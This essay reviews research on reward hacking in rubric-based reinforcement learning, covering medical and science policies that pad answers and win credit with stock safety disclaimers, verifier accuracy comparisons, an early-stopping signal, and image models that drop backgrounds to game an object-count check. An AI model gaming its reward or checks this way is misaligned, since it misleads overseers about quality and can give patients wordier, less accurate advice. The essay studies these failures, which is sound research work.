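Even perfect regrading would miss whatever the rubric leaves out. To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

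Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

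Overall quality fell in all four runs. A better verifier reduced the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the judges still didn't prefer the trained policy to the original.

Mahmoud and colleagues connect these losses to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 rubric items, about 26 per prompt, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and 8.6% to checking for faults. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the fault checks fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, a requirement that a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence.

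A small calculation shows why such a rubric encourages padding. Suppose each listed fact is worth 4% of the reward, and so is the item "contains no incorrect statements". If an extra sentence has a 30% chance of covering a listed fact and a 10% chance of being wrong, adding it gains 1.2 percentage points on average and loses 0.4, or nothing if the response already contains an error.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it directly by training a policy on a rubric that gives more weight to faults.

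Even the instructions for the judges without the rubric listed five qualities, including concision and relevance, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. In effect, the experiment compares a detailed rubric that rarely penalizes length with a general one that often does. This probably makes the 78.4% higher than it would have been with a more neutral question, but it doesn't make the result wrong, since patients may well agree with the general rubric.

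For the medical summary, the developer could show nurses and patients pairs of summaries in random order and ask only which they would rather give or receive. With 300 pairs and no ties, a win rate between about 44% and 56% is consistent with no preference.

### Counting words and false claims

In the medical run with the strong verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers got longer in every run, especially with the weak verifiers. Longer answers contain more claims, so they can contain more false ones even if the policy is as accurate as before.

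The ratings for factual correctness don't distinguish these cases, because the judges' instructions tied the scale to the number of errors. One or two false claims meant a 5, and five or more meant a 1. At a 10% error rate, an answer with 20 claims would contain two errors and get a 5, while an answer with 56 claims would contain five or six and get a 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the rubric items that reward content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). Comparing answers across prompts would have hidden this pattern, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors.

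A developer should report both the number of false claims and the error rate. The number matters because a patient may act on any false claim. The rate shows whether the policy has become less accurate or just wordier, which affects the remedy. A length limit would help with wordiness but might do little for a policy that had started to invent facts.

Results on a second set of prompts, HealthBench, also point to length as a cause. The trained policy's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original model's, compared with 2.8 times on the first set, and the overall rating fell by just 0.24 points. By majority vote, the judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of these prompts, excluding ties, compared with 82% on the first set. The paper links the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on faults. But the policy was trained on different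 rubrics, and these judges saw no rubrics at all. The smaller increase in length is a more likely explanation, although the prompts also differed.

### Deciding when to stop

The training score is a poor guide to when to stop. In the weak-verifier medical run, it was still near its highest point at the end, after about 475 steps, although the panel's score had peaked at step 250. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's figures, though the paper reports a quarter). With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

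Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the policy's writing still depends on seeing the rubric. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, samples ten responses to each prompt, and computes

gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric)] / length of y in tokens.

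Here y is a response written with the rubric visible, and π is the probability the policy assigns to it. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

Within each run, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the same time as the panel's score peaked. Across the three model sizes in the medical setting, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while following the training verifier's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. These losses are small, so the gap is mainly useful for saving computation and for confirming that the training score has become largely uninformative.

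The gap can't measure what the rubric omits, because it is measured against a response that follows the rubric. With both strong verifiers, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges that weren't shown the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

Stopping training early works better for the first fault than for the second. If the panel's score rises and then falls, the developer can go back to the checkpoint where it peaked. If results on the comparison without the rubric get worse while the panel's score is still rising, going back to an earlier checkpoint only limits the damage, and the rubric needs new criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training begins, because methods applied during training, such as dropping random criteria at each step, leave the rubric's defects in place.

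### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in September 2026, four months after the Scale AI paper. They trained Qwen3 models with 12 verifiers on medical, legal and financial questions, and had three frontier models grade the results. The table shows some of their results on hard HealthBench questions. Accuracy is the verifier's agreement with the frontier models on individual criteria.

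| Training verifier | Accuracy | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 82% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None (starting model) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A verifier that was right 65% of the time trained the larger policy about as well as one that was right 81% of the time. Across all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier came within 1 point, on average, of training with the best verifier tested, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the frontier models'. No policy was trained on the frontier models' grades, so they aren't part of the 1-point comparison.

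The title's claim that training is "robust to erroneous rewards" goes further than these results support. After training with the least accurate verifier, the smallest policy gave answers about one token long. With the 77%-accurate Qwen3 8B as the verifier, every policy ended well below its starting score, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't determine why.

Error rate alone doesn't explain why the two papers disagree. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier that the Scale AI policy exploited, had 83% accuracy on medical criteria, and Gemma 4 26B had 79%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different responses and rubrics, but it gives no reason to expect worse results from GPT-4o-mini. Subject and policy size don't explain the disagreement either, because both papers include medical questions and policies of similar size.

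The length of training explains more. The Scale AI medical runs went through 12,519 prompts five times, or about 62,600 prompts, while the HealthBench runs by Plesner and colleagues used about 12,000. At step 50 of the Scale AI runs, the weak and strong verifiers had produced almost identical HealthBench scores (0.2445 and 0.2447), but the strong verifier led by 1.2 points at step 100 and 3.9 points at step 450. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped at step 100, they too might have concluded that a weak verifier was good enough.

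The papers also measure different things. Plesner and colleagues used only a rubric to grade their policies, so their results can't show what the rubric misses. By their standard, the Scale AI policy trained with the strong medical verifier would count as a success because its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model.

The newer experiments also show signs of padding. In the legal and financial runs, average responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35% and 96% of responses by the end. The 96% came from the financial run with GPT oss 120B, which was also the strong verifier at Scale AI. That run scored 0.38, while most of the others scored about 0.45, even though GPT oss 120B was among the most accurate verifiers. The cut-off answers may account for much of the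 difference.

Whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic probably matters as well. Suppose a verifier makes random errors in 20% of its verdicts. A summary that warns about bleeding gets credit 80% of the time and one that doesn't gets it 20% of the time, so giving the warning still raises the expected reward. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier work on coding tests, in which random errors in up to 20% of rewards lowered performance by only about 1 point. Suppose instead that the verifier always accepts "side effects are possible" as a warning about bleeding. Its error rate on the starting model's summaries might be lower than 20%, but a policy that learns to use the phrase gets no extra reward for giving the real warning.

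Their new data only weakly support this account. For the 8B policies, the rate of undeserved credit explained about 4% of the variation in scores, and the rate of wrongly withheld credit explained about 1%. Differences between verifiers explained 43% in total, so most of what makes a verifier good or bad for training remains unidentified. A direct test would hold the error rate fixed and change only the type of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed suited to this, in which researchers add chosen biases to a verifier and see which ones lead to gaming.

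Until someone runs that test, a verifier that takes little compute is a reasonable choice for a short run. For a longer run, its accuracy before training is not enough to justify using it, because the policy will move toward responses that the accuracy test did not include.

### Adding a taste reward to a check

A second reward may not stop the policy from gaming the first. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the image model learned to leave out backgrounds when its only reward was GenEval, which checks whether the image contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colors. Such shortcuts sometimes appeared very early in training. Adding HPS, a reward model for human preferences, delayed them but didn't end them, so the paper recommends stopping training early.

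Models trained on human preferences alone drifted toward recurring styles and colors that the reward model favored. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that policies exploit the weaker reward models in a mixture. If so, adding an unreliable measure of taste could give the policy another weakness to exploit.

The evidence for the delay is a set of example images, with no count of how often the shortcuts appeared. Slower training could also produce a delay. In the main experiments with several rewards, GenEval shared the same 300 training iterations with HPS and a reward for matching the prompt, and only a third of the prompts came from GenEval's set. The larger model scored 0.924 on GenEval in these experiments, compared with 0.976 when it trained on GenEval alone. The smaller model scored 0.499, compared with 0.639 when it trained on GenEval alone.

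The researchers dealt with this problem when they tested a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty seemed to reduce gaming only because it slowed training. When they compared runs that had reached similar rewards, the images had similar faults. Comparing images from runs with equal GenEval scores would likewise show whether the preference reward does more than slow training.

### Whether separate rewards are harder to game

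In their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues write that reward models with separate scores provide "a much less exploitable optimization target". They don't report an experiment comparing separate and single rewards under the same conditions. They cite ArmoRM as one such system, but its creators never trained a policy against it.

Single scores can be gamed. *HARVE* tested eight reward models on pairs containing a sound answer and one altered to game the score. On average, the models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But *HARVE* didn't test any models with separate scores, which might have failed just as often.

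Policies can also game separate scores. The Scale AI rubrics divided quality into about 26 items per prompt, and policies gamed both the verifier and the rubric. The translation policy in *MO-GRPO* had two separate rewards and ignored one of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding up the verdicts on each criterion can reward the wrong behavior even when every verdict is accurate. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute gaming to the compression of many qualities into one number, which also happens when rubric verdicts are added up.

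The fairest tests change only one thing at a time, and their results depend on whether the feedback or the verdicts are separated. When Zhang and colleagues added separate ratings to a reward model's training data, the policy gamed the reward less, even though it trained on a single preference score. This supports the claim for feedback. But in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, separate verdicts did worse than one judgment of the whole rubric, which counts against the claim for verdicts that a formula adds up.

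Separate verdicts on each criterion make gaming easier to detect. Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate an exploitation rate and sort the verifier's errors only because it had scored each criterion separately. With a single rating out of 10, they could have seen that the panel disagreed, but not which missing warning or half-met requirement had been given credit.
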